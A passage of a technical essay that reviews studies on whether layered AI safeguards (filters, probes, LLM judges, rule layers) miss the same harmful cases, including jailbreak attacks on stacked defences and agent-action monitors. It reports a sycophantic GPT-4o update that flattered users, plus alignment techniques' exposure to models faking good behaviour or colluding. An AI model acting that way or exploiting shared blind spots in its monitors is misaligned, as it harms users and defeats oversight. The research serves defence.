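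Safeguards that share a written policy can fail together, as programs built from the same specification can. If a developer trains both the filter and the model to enforce a list of forbidden subjects, neither learns to stop a harm missing from the list. Similar graders may also cause joint failures. When one model scores answers during training and a similar one checks them before release, the second is likely to miss errors that the first rewards.

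The main drawback of N-version programming was always the cost of writing a program several times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models can write code cheaply. But if one model writes all the versions, they come from a much narrower population than 27 students at two universities.

### The same wrong answers

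Similarity between language models' mistakes is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often every pair of models on two public leaderboards chose the same wrong option when both answered incorrectly. On Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

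These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they are not joint miss rates. A filter that can only pass or stop a text has one way to miss a harmful one, so two filters that both miss it would always agree. The results are still useful because they suggest that the models share misconceptions. Models that found the same questions hard and guessed would not choose the same wrong option so often.

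Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same basic architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 points more often. Buying the two most accurate models from different companies may therefore provide less diversity than it seems to.

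Mistakes in the answer keys could explain part of the effect of accuracy. If a key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer, and the leaderboard will record this as a shared error. But such mistakes can hardly explain the most extreme case, in which Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Neither company has publicly described a connection between the two models, yet a customer who used one to check the other would in effect have been using the same model twice.

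Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty employers, each of which interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If each employer ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of them (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case the shared low rankings were correct. But a good applicant whom the models rank too low gains much less from applying to twenty employers than they would if the rankings were independent.

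### Judges that resemble the models they judge

Raw agreement is a misleading measure of similarity because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two independent models that are each correct 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, an expected agreement of 82%. A standard correction is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

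If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. For two models with the same accuracy, this κ equals the miss correlation φ.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to include a model's confidence in each option. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Like Kim and colleagues' results, this finding comes from models that are now old, so we can't tell from it how similar the best current models are.

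Goel and colleagues' experiment with judges is more directly relevant to safeguards. Nine models judged 39 models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the small Qwen had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama 51%.

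A judge model that makes the same error as the model it evaluates will accept the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on HELM, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Developers sometimes use a different model to judge a model's answers, but this is not enough if the two make similar mistakes.

### Ten forecasters or one

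In forecasting, too, the value of a second opinion depends on whether its errors differ from those of the first. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each forecast's error was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no). The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

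Error correlation exaggerates the similarity of the three models, which Spiro describes as a single oracle with noise. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50% would both have an error of −0.5 when the outcome is yes and +0.5 when it is no. Their errors would have a correlation of 1, although they share no false belief. Any event that is hard to predict pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of similarity. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human preferences and similar architectures as possible causes, but the study cannot separate them.

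Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, studied copies of one model. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, traded in a simulated market by betting on which of two answers to a question was true. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so the copies weren't forecasting real events. Their errors had an average correlation ρ of about 0.70. Begin and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

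N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If N forecasters have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N. Setting this equal to σ² / N_eff, the variance for N_eff independent forecasters, and solving for N_eff gives the formula. With ten copies and a ρ of 0.70, N_eff is about 1.4. Adding more copies cannot raise it above 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. In the simulated market, 40 copies were no more accurate than one.

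N_eff measures how much averaging reduces error, not how many independent layers a stack is equivalent to, but both numbers fall as errors become more alike. When Begin and colleagues compared small models from four different families, the correlation was 0.40, which would make ten such models equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

Researchers have traced much of the correlation to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Because the comparison is between copies of the same model, it shows that preference training makes a model more consistent with itself, but not whether it makes different companies' models more alike. The result matters most for a developer who uses one model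 both to answer and to judge, or who counts several runs of one judge as several opinions.

### Shared errors or hard questions

All these findings compare models with a baseline, which is an assumption about how independent models would behave. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that the conclusion depends heavily on that baseline. Garg also co-authored the study by Kim and colleagues, and the new paper reanalyses data from the same two leaderboards.

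The earlier baselines accounted for each model's accuracy but treated all questions as equally difficult. Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty too, using a method psychologists use to design exams. It estimates the probability that a model with skill s answers a question correctly as Φ(as + d), where d reflects how easy the question is, a reflects how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. They checked whether models still agreed more than these probabilities would predict. Most of the excess agreement shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

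This might mean that the models share few errors beyond finding the same questions hard. But the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own results, which is a problem if the models are alike. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations almost disappeared, because a question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. As they added models from other companies, the correlations among OpenAI's models came back. They also prove that, for any pattern of agreement, some sufficiently flexible baseline will make the models look independent.

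They conclude that the data are not yet sufficient to show which explanation is right. The joint miss rate, which is what matters for a stack's safety, is the same under either. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, two versions fail independently on any given input, and differences in difficulty between inputs explain all the excess in their joint failures, but the inputs that both versions miss still get through. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs, writing that operationally "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input".

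The right remedy depends on why the filters fail together. If two filters miss the same texts because they descend from the same model, replacing one with a filter of different origin should help. If those texts are hard for every language model, another language model will probably miss them too, and the developer needs a method that can catch them easily.

### Weaknesses that alignment techniques share

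Developers can also look for shared weaknesses before they have any failures to count. Dung and Mai, whose example of ten techniques showed how much independence matters, examined seven real or proposed techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of these ratings with those of an AI model that follows written principles.
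- Weak-to-strong training teaches a capable model with labels from a less capable supervisor.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and a new system learns from the combined result.

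They then asked which of seven conditions could make each technique fail. In the table, which follows the version published in 2026, "yes" means that the technique may fail under that condition.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost | no | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
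| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
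| Lessons from training carry over in dangerous ways | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven weaknesses. All three take a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a large body of text and adjust it using a person's or another model's judgement of its answers. If the judge cannot recognise a bad answer, each technique may reward it. A model that has learned to fake good behaviour could do so under any of the three.

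They also have no built-in protection against emergent misalignment. In experiments by Betley and colleagues, which Dung and Mai cite, further training on the narrow task of writing insecure code made RLHF-trained language models behave badly in many unrelated situations. Dung and Mai extend the concern to the other two techniques because those adjust a model in much the same way.

The table's entry for iterated amplification is unreliable. In the table, neither faked good behaviour nor collusion is a weakness of the technique, but according to the accompanying text, the AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Dung and Mai's 2025 preprint contains the same contradiction. If the text is right, the technique has four weaknesses instead of two, which undermines their claim that it and Scientist AI have the fewest. The text also lists very high capabilities as a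 weakness of Scientist AI, which the table marks as "unclear".

The table records judgements about conditions that may never occur, and it gives no probabilities. Two techniques that share five weaknesses might fail together less often than two that share only one, if that one condition is likely enough. The table is best used as nuclear engineers use an initial beta factor, to decide which shared failures to study first. The condition in the last row deserves particular attention because it affects six of the seven techniques. It is also the only definite weakness that debate and representation engineering share, so using both would still leave it uncovered.

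### How a flattering model passed its checks

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how different kinds of checks can fail together. OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had gone through several checks, which OpenAI described the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Automated tests measured the model's abilities and behaviour, and safety tests checked for dangerous answers. Experienced staff tried it in conversation, and a small share of users received it in a trial against the existing version. The automated results looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model.

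None of the automated tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy, so good scores on them were no evidence that the problem was absent. The medical assistant has the same kind of gap, because none of its filters checks whether a claim is true.

The trial failed for a different reason. OpenAI had added a reward to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and it notes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The trial also relied on users' reactions. Much the same preference for agreeable answers that had helped to cause the fault in training made the faulty model look better in the trial, so the fault made approval more likely.

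The staff who tried the model came closest to catching the problem. Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test scores and the favourable trial and decided to release the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The human check had partly worked, but it could not stop the release by itself. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numerical results are good.

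## Measurements of whether AI safeguards fail together

OpenAI could work out afterwards why several checks had missed the same fault in GPT-4o, but one incident can't show how often safeguards fail together. To measure that, researchers must run several safeguards on the same bad cases and record which cases each one misses. Such records are rare because most published tests cover one safeguard at a time, but two studies from 2026 provide them, one for checks on AI agents' actions and the other for defences against jailbreaks.

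### Rules and judges on the same actions

An agent that can run commands might delete a database or publish a password in a single step, so developers often put a check between the agent and its tools. Yang tested five such checks on 1,119 proposed actions whose correct verdicts were known: 560 should be blocked, 379 allowed and 180 given a warning.

One check was a layer of 174 fixed rules that each look for a particular pattern in the action's text. The other four were judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Every check could allow the action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human for review. Yang hid the written descriptions of the actions from the judges because many of them revealed the answer.

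If a referral to a human counts as a catch, Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions they should have blocked, or 10.5%, and the rules missed 13.4%. Haiku also missed 29 of the 59 actions that Opus missed, so these two judges, the pair mentioned earlier, had a joint miss rate of 5.2% instead of the 1.1% predicted if their misses were independent. The rules missed only 7 of those 59, so their joint miss rate with Opus was 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%.

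The other pairs followed the same pattern. If referrals count as misses, two judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09. A value above 2 means the misses overlap slightly less than chance would predict. All four judges together were worth only 1.65. Rules and judges probably tend to miss different actions because a rule compares characters, while a judge interprets what a command would do. But Yang had only one rule layer accurate enough to test this, so the explanation rests on a single example.

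Using judges from different companies helped very little. Yang ran a DeepSeek judge on 431 of the bad actions. Pairing it with any of the other judges was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairing two Claude models. Pairing it with the rules was worth 1.83 layers.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a similar overlap in a task unrelated to safety. Nine judges from seven model families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. By the formula that Begin and colleagues used for forecasters, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli counted as correct the answer that most of 100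 human annotators had chosen, and deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

The overlap between judges seems more stable than their individual scores. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 bad actions and raised false alarms on 4 of the 379 harmless ones. When Yang repeated the test with the older Sonnet 4.6, that model missed only 21 bad actions but raised 76 false alarms. In that repeat, pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules plus a judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18.

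A tester also needs to know which model gave each verdict. Yang requested Opus 5 throughout the main test, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was the model name attached to each reply, which Yang had recorded.

### Cases referred to a human

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 bad actions, far more often than any other layer. Five of Yang's results changed depending on whether those answers counted as catches or misses.

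| Result | Review counts as caught | Review counts as missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and each Claude judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions missed by all three Claude judges that GPT-5.5 caught | 21 of 26 | 13 of 32 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 plus a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

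Yang describes all five as reversals, though some are changes of degree. In each case, counting a referral as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better. It appeared to be by far the most accurate judge, and its misses appeared to overlap least with the others', which also made a second vendor look more useful than it was.

The right way to count depends on what the human does with the referred case, and Yang had no data on that. If reviewers stop a share h of the bad actions they receive, GPT-5.5's effective miss rate is:

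(8 + 47(1 − h)) / 560

The 8 are actions that GPT-5.5 allowed or only warned about. If reviewers stop 80% of what they receive, the rate is 3.1%. If no one reads the referrals and the actions go ahead, it is 9.8%. A judge's score depends mostly on who handles its referrals, so a developer's report of the score is incomplete without that information.

### What an additional layer catches

A layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to what it adds to a stack. The three Claude judges together missed 32 bad actions, if referrals count as misses. GPT-5.5 would have caught 13 of these, and the rules would have caught 28. The rules were the better addition even though they missed 13.9% of bad actions on their own, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

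A layer can also improve without the stack as a whole catching more actions. Yang added rules for cloud services, which lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught no action that any combination of three judges had missed. Almost all the actions they did catch came from one set of test cases, and all four judges had already caught every one of those.

In that set, counting referrals as catches reduced the rules' misses from 46 to 29. Sonnet missed 3 of the original 46, and all 3 were among the remaining 29, so the joint miss rate did not change. But φ between the rules and Sonnet rose from 0.18 to 0.27, because the shared misses were now a larger share of the rules' misses. A developer could therefore wrongly conclude from the rules' score alone that the pair had improved, or from φ alone that it had got worse.

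Even a very weak layer can catch bad actions that other layers miss. On its own, a list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of bad actions, yet it caught two or three of the actions that each combination of three judges had let through. Yang recommends using φ to choose candidates that work in different ways and then testing the assembled stack.

### Rules on unfamiliar cases

The rule layer missed 6.2% of bad actions in a set of 300 cases, 6.1% in a set of 630, and 52.9% in a set of 189, so its average miss rate hides a large difference between the sets.

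Yang had used the 300 cases to tune the rules. The 630 cases came later, but Yang (2026) explains in *AgentTrust* that whenever one of them revealed a missing rule, Yang added the rule to the software and kept the case in the test. The low miss rate on that set therefore partly reflects fixes made for those same cases. The remaining 189 cases covered areas the default rules did not target, such as cloud accounts, databases and software packages, and the rules missed 46 of the 87 bad actions among them.

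A fixed rule catches only what its author anticipated. *AgentTrust* (2026), a later report on the same software, describes such rules as precise on known threats but argues that writing more of them cannot overcome their limits. Independence then offers little protection, because a second layer that misses 53% of bad actions, independently of the first, still lets through more than half of what the first misses.

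Yang also tried the layers on 558 risky commands that another research team had collected. Every layer missed most of them. The rules missed 431, and the three Claude judges missed between 336 and 407. On the rescaled measure, where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is full independence, the rules plus a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, down from 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own cases. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, so the rules were still a more useful addition to a judge than a second judge was, but by a smaller margin.

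This difference matters because the tested rules come from AgentTrust, software that Yang introduced in a sole-authored paper. Yang also labelled the 300 cases and offers commercial licences for the software on request. The product benefits from a finding that rules add what judges cannot. However, Yang openly reports the 52.9% miss rate, has published the layers' verdicts and the analysis scripts, and withdrew seven conclusions that failed further checks. Still, the commands from the other team are least exposed to this conflict of interest, and they give the weaker result.

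### Why independence remains unproven

Yang found no significant correlation between the rules and any judge, but there may have been too few joint misses to detect one. The rules and Opus shared only seven misses, and the rules and GPT-5.5 shared two when referrals counted as catches.

Combining the three sets of cases may also have hidden a small correlation. The median φ between the rules and a judge was almost exactly zero across all 560 bad actions, but it was −0.08 in the set used for tuning and about +0.09 and +0.10 in the other two. None of these values is statistically distinguishable from zero. Still, even a φ of 0.1 can nearly double a joint miss rate, so the data don't rule out a correlation large enough to matter.

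To establish independence, Yang had to rule out any important correlation. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules miss, divided by the odds that it misses an action the rules catch. The ratio is 1 if the failures are independent, and Yang decided in advance that anything between 0.5 and 2 would be close enough. When referrals counted as catches, no pair's 90% interval fell within these limits. The interval was 0.36 to 1.35 for the rules and Sonnet, and 0.31 to 10.02 for the rules and GPT-5.5. For three of the four pairs, the interval would have been too wide even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1. When referrals counted as misses, the interval for the rules and Sonnet did fall within the limits, at 0.51 to 1.59, but the result was no longer significant after a correction for testing four pairs.

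Yang had also set a looser standard, that φ should be below 0.30. All four pairs met it, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, two judges whose misses were clearly correlated. Yang therefore rejected the standard as too weak to be evidence of independence.

The test cases were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can look for actions that defeat the particular layers in use. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that attacks that reliably made monitors approve a fraudulent payment affected only monitors that read the same source of evidence.

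### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured joint failure against an adversary that adapts. They protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, with seven safeguards:

- two filters that look for statistically unusual text, one using the likelihood of each stretch of text and the other looking for anomalous words or word fragments
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, one at an early stage of processing and one in the middle
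- a guard model with 8 billion parameters that classifies text as safe or unsafe
- a standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse harmful requests
- an aggregator that runs the model on several slightly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses

An automated attack then tried to obtain harmful answers to 100 requests, and another model graded the answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed used these attacks to measure three quantities:

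- whether the same requests are vulnerable when the attack targets each safeguard separately
- whether two safeguards miss the same prompts when both receive identical input
- how often an attack on the assembled stack succeeds

The formula for φ applies only when the safeguards are tested on identical inputs, whereas a deployer needs to know what gets through all the safeguards together.

### Repeated attacks with no safeguard

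When the attack targeted each safeguard separately, it tended to succeed on the same requests. The correlations for the fifteen pairs without the guard model, which blocked almost everything, ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. These correlations look like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed checked the correlations between safeguards against a baseline, running the attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguard. These runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, or 0.620 on average. The highest correlation between two safeguards was 0.026 above that average, a difference well within the spread of the three baseline values. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two of these safeguards share a weakness beyond what already appears when the model has no safeguard.

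The baseline changed the study's conclusion. An earlier version of *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 and argued that safeguards fail together because they all depend on the model they protect. The revision still treats this explanation as possible but says the data do not require it. It also corrects a flaw in earlier work, where attacks on different safeguards could use the same random numbers. When they did, two safeguards that did nothing would face identical attacks and appear to fail together.

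Most of the correlation came from differences in difficulty, since some harmful requests succeed easily against the unprotected model and others hardly ever do. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model lowered the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. A statistical model of difficulty gave a similar reduction, 83%. With Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from the same period that refuses more readily, the first method gave a reduction of only 34%.

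Estimates of the role of difficulty vary just as much between studies. For Yang's pairs of judges, difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which other layers Yang used to measure difficulty and how referrals were counted. Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and the main estimate was that it explained 7% of the accuracy gap between the nine judges and independent judges. A question that people find clear may still be hard for every language model, so human disagreement can easily underestimate difficulty for the models. The size of the unexplained part depends on the baseline, as Jo and colleagues argued about leaderboards.

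### Identical prompts

For the second quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard. The correlation between the likelihood filter and the early probe was exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on the unprotected model's answers. The result therefore doesn't show that the two safeguards had identical weaknesses, as a correlation of 1 normally would.

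If a safeguard's results correlate almost perfectly with those of the unprotected model on the same 800 prompts, the safeguard is not changing the outcome. By that test, four of the seven safeguards did almost nothing, while the guard model blocked 786 of the prompts.

The number of prompts a safeguard blocks can also be misleading about how much protection it adds. With Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its results had a correlation of 0.965 with the unprotected model's, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The word-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but its correlation was 0.520, so it stopped many more prompts that would otherwise have succeeded.

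### Which layer produced the refusal

A refusal by a protected system can come from a filter or from the model behind it, and published safety scores usually count both together. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the refusals credited to a filter, or guardrail, came from the filter itself. When the filter blocks a request, it sends a fixed message and the model never answers. The researchers could therefore count the fixed messages, then count the model's own refusals among the remaining responses. They did this with responses already collected.

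Researchers placed WildGuard, a text-only filter, in front of two open models that accept text and images. Each test used 100 harmful requests.

| What the filter received | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful text, because it was in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41 to 45% |
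| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The 99% figure cannot occur in a deployed system, because a real filter never receives the plain version of a disguised request, but test software can accidentally supply that version. Zhang and colleagues found benchmark records that stored the plain and disguised versions together without marking which one a defence should read. They do not claim that this has inflated any particular published score.

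A system's safety score can be almost the same whether or not its filter works. In another of their tests, which put the harmful text in images, a system with a text-only filter refused 91 of 100 requests, and one with a filter that also reads images refused all 100. The text-only filter produced none of the 91 refusals, while the other filter produced 99 of the 100. A developer who relied on the text-only system's combined score might think both of its layers worked on this kind of input when only one did.

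The filter's share of refusals includes requests that the model would have refused anyway, because the filter acts first. To find how much protection the filter adds, a tester has to compare the system with and without it. The filter lowered the rate of successful attacks by 9 to 20 percentage points when it received the disguised requests as sent, and by 38 to 59 points when it received the plain requests.

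The split also does not show how much the two layers' misses overlap. In one test, the filter blocked 28 of 100 requests and the model refused 34 of the other 72, but this does not show how the model would have responded to the 28 it never received. Measuring φ requires giving all 100 requests to each layer.

### The assembled stack

Testing every layer on every input still doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of how often the whole stack will fail. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the stack's joint miss rate by counting the requests on which every safeguard had failed when attacked separately. They then attacked the assembled stack. Without the guard model, the six remaining safeguards let through 57.3% of the requests, compared with an estimate of 47.3%. The best of the six had let through 64.7% on its own, so stacking them reduced the miss rate by 7.4 percentage points, less than half the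 estimated 17.4.

They also assembled four pairs of safeguards. Each pair let through 6.7 to 8.7 percentage points more than its estimate, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute such gaps to interactions between safeguards.

But a gap of this size would appear even if the safeguards did nothing, because the attack does not succeed on exactly the same requests every time. Against the unprotected model it succeeded on about 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs. The share of requests on which two separate runs both succeed is therefore about:

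0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

A stack of two useless safeguards would let through 74% of requests, but attacking each safeguard separately would give an estimate of 67%. The gaps for the four pairs are about as large as this seven-point difference, so they are weak evidence that the safeguards interfered with one another. The estimate is still too optimistic to rely on.

### More refusals than the parts predict

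Harmless prompts give much better evidence of interference. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave 100 of them to each safeguard around Vicuna, and at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60. If refusals had been independent, the expected number would have been 81. The overlap helped here by reducing the number of harmless prompts refused.

The assembled stack refused 83 harmless prompts, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The attack's randomness cannot explain the difference, because the harmless prompts involved no attack and the count was the same in all three runs. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398, compared with about 360 predicted from the individual safeguards.

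Alotaibi and Ahmed's explanation is that some safeguards change the input to others. The standing instruction makes the model more likely to refuse, and the aggregator replaces one prompt with several altered copies, so the probes read the activity of a model that is already behaving differently. A developer who tests the safeguards separately cannot see these combined effects.

The full stack refused 83% of harmless requests, which would make it useless as a public assistant. The guard model alone refused 26%. The full stack let through 2.3% of the attacks, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The other six safeguards therefore added many false alarms but little or no measurable protection.

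### Measuring strong safeguards

The guard model's correlations (φ) with the other six safeguards were only 0.01 to 0.11, but this does not show that it failed independently, because φ has a low ceiling when miss rates are very different. With miss rates of 3% for the guard model and 72% for the likelihood filter, φ cannot exceed about 0.11. The measured value was 0.110, which is what one would expect if the filter missed everything that the guard model missed.

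Stronger safeguards leave fewer failures to study. Llama 2 is much more resistant than Vicuna, and the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests even without safeguards. The correlations between repeated runs were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, too scattered to serve as a baseline. The full stack let through none of 300 attempts, which is reassuring but does not show whether its layers would fail together on the rare attack that succeeds.

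A different attack can also make a strong safeguard look much weaker. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second automated attack on Vicuna, with about a thirtieth as many attempts per request as the original. It did worse against the six other safeguards but got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the original attack. Researchers who estimate φ or the joint miss rate therefore need to say which attack they used.

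Grading the answers adds more uncertainty. When the grading model judged the same answer twice, its verdicts differed in 4.7% of cases, and a human annotator labelled more answers harmful than the model did. Using the human labels where they were available lowered the baseline correlation from 0.620 to 0.594, and no pair of safeguards had a correlation above that baseline. The main finding therefore holds with the human labels, although the annotator was one of the researchers.

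The two main studies have different limitations. Yang tested recent judges on realistic agent actions but without an attacker, so the results show how often layers failed together on those cases, but not how they would perform against someone looking for inputs that all the layers miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed used an attacker, but the models they protected are three years old and far weaker than current ones. They also tested only single prompts, with no long conversations, retrieved documents or agent actions. Their numbers are poor predictions for a current system, but any system needs to be tested both as a bare model and with all its safeguards in place.

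As safeguards improve, much larger tests are needed to measure whether they fail together. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of bad cases. In a test with 560 bad cases, as in Yang's study, the expected number of joint misses is 0.06 if the layers fail independently and 0.6 if their failures have a φ of 0.1. The test would probably find none in either case. With 5,000 bad cases, the expected numbers would be 0.5 and 5.5, and a developer could begin to tell the difference.

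## When more layers add little or do harm

A larger test can show how often layers fail together on the cases it contains. In use, an attacker may choose the cases, and people may behave differently because they know the safeguards are there. Critics of layered defence raise both problems, and also object to the cost of extra layers and to the idea that accidents happen only when barriers fail.

### Attackers look for what the layers share

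Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that whether duplicating a defence helps against an attacker depends on the attack. They are replying to the many security engineers who doubt that it helps, reasoning that anyone who can defeat one copy can defeat two.

Computers rely on the internet's 13 root servers to look up addresses, and the service keeps running if any one of them works. Fires and hardware faults at distant sites are almost independent, so the duplication protects very well against accidents. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server needs 13 times the effort. But an attacker who finds a flaw in software that all the servers share can break into all of them with hardly more effort than one. And if corrupt data on one server can spread to the rest, the attacker only has to break into the weakest, so each additional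 server makes the system less safe.

Some engineers also object that probabilities make no sense for deliberate attacks, since attackers know exactly what they are doing. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the system's owner does not know, and needs probabilities to compare designs. They recommend measuring each defence separately for each type of attack, because attackers control how common each type is. If two layers' misses are independent within each type, the joint miss rate is:

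P = s₁a₁b₁ + s₂a₂b₂ + …

Here s₁ is the share of attacks that belong to type 1, and a₁ and b₁ are the two layers' miss rates on that type. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and 10% are disguised, and a developer can choose among three filters:

| Miss rate | Crude attacks | Disguised attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Filter B | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| Filter C | 20% | 10% | 19% |
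| A and B together | 0.25% | 30% | 3.2% |
| A and C together | 1% | 5% | 1.4% |

Multiplying the average miss rates of A and B gives 1%, less than a third of the true figure. An attacker who discovers that disguised attacks work better will send nothing else, and 30% of them will get through. Filter C has a much worse average miss rate than B, but pairing it with A gives the attacker at most a 5% chance of getting through. Each layer should be strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others, which Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity.

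Tailoring works only against types of attack the designer has thought of. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to a different attack, the miss rate of their strongest safeguard rose about sixfold.

### One strong layer or several weak ones

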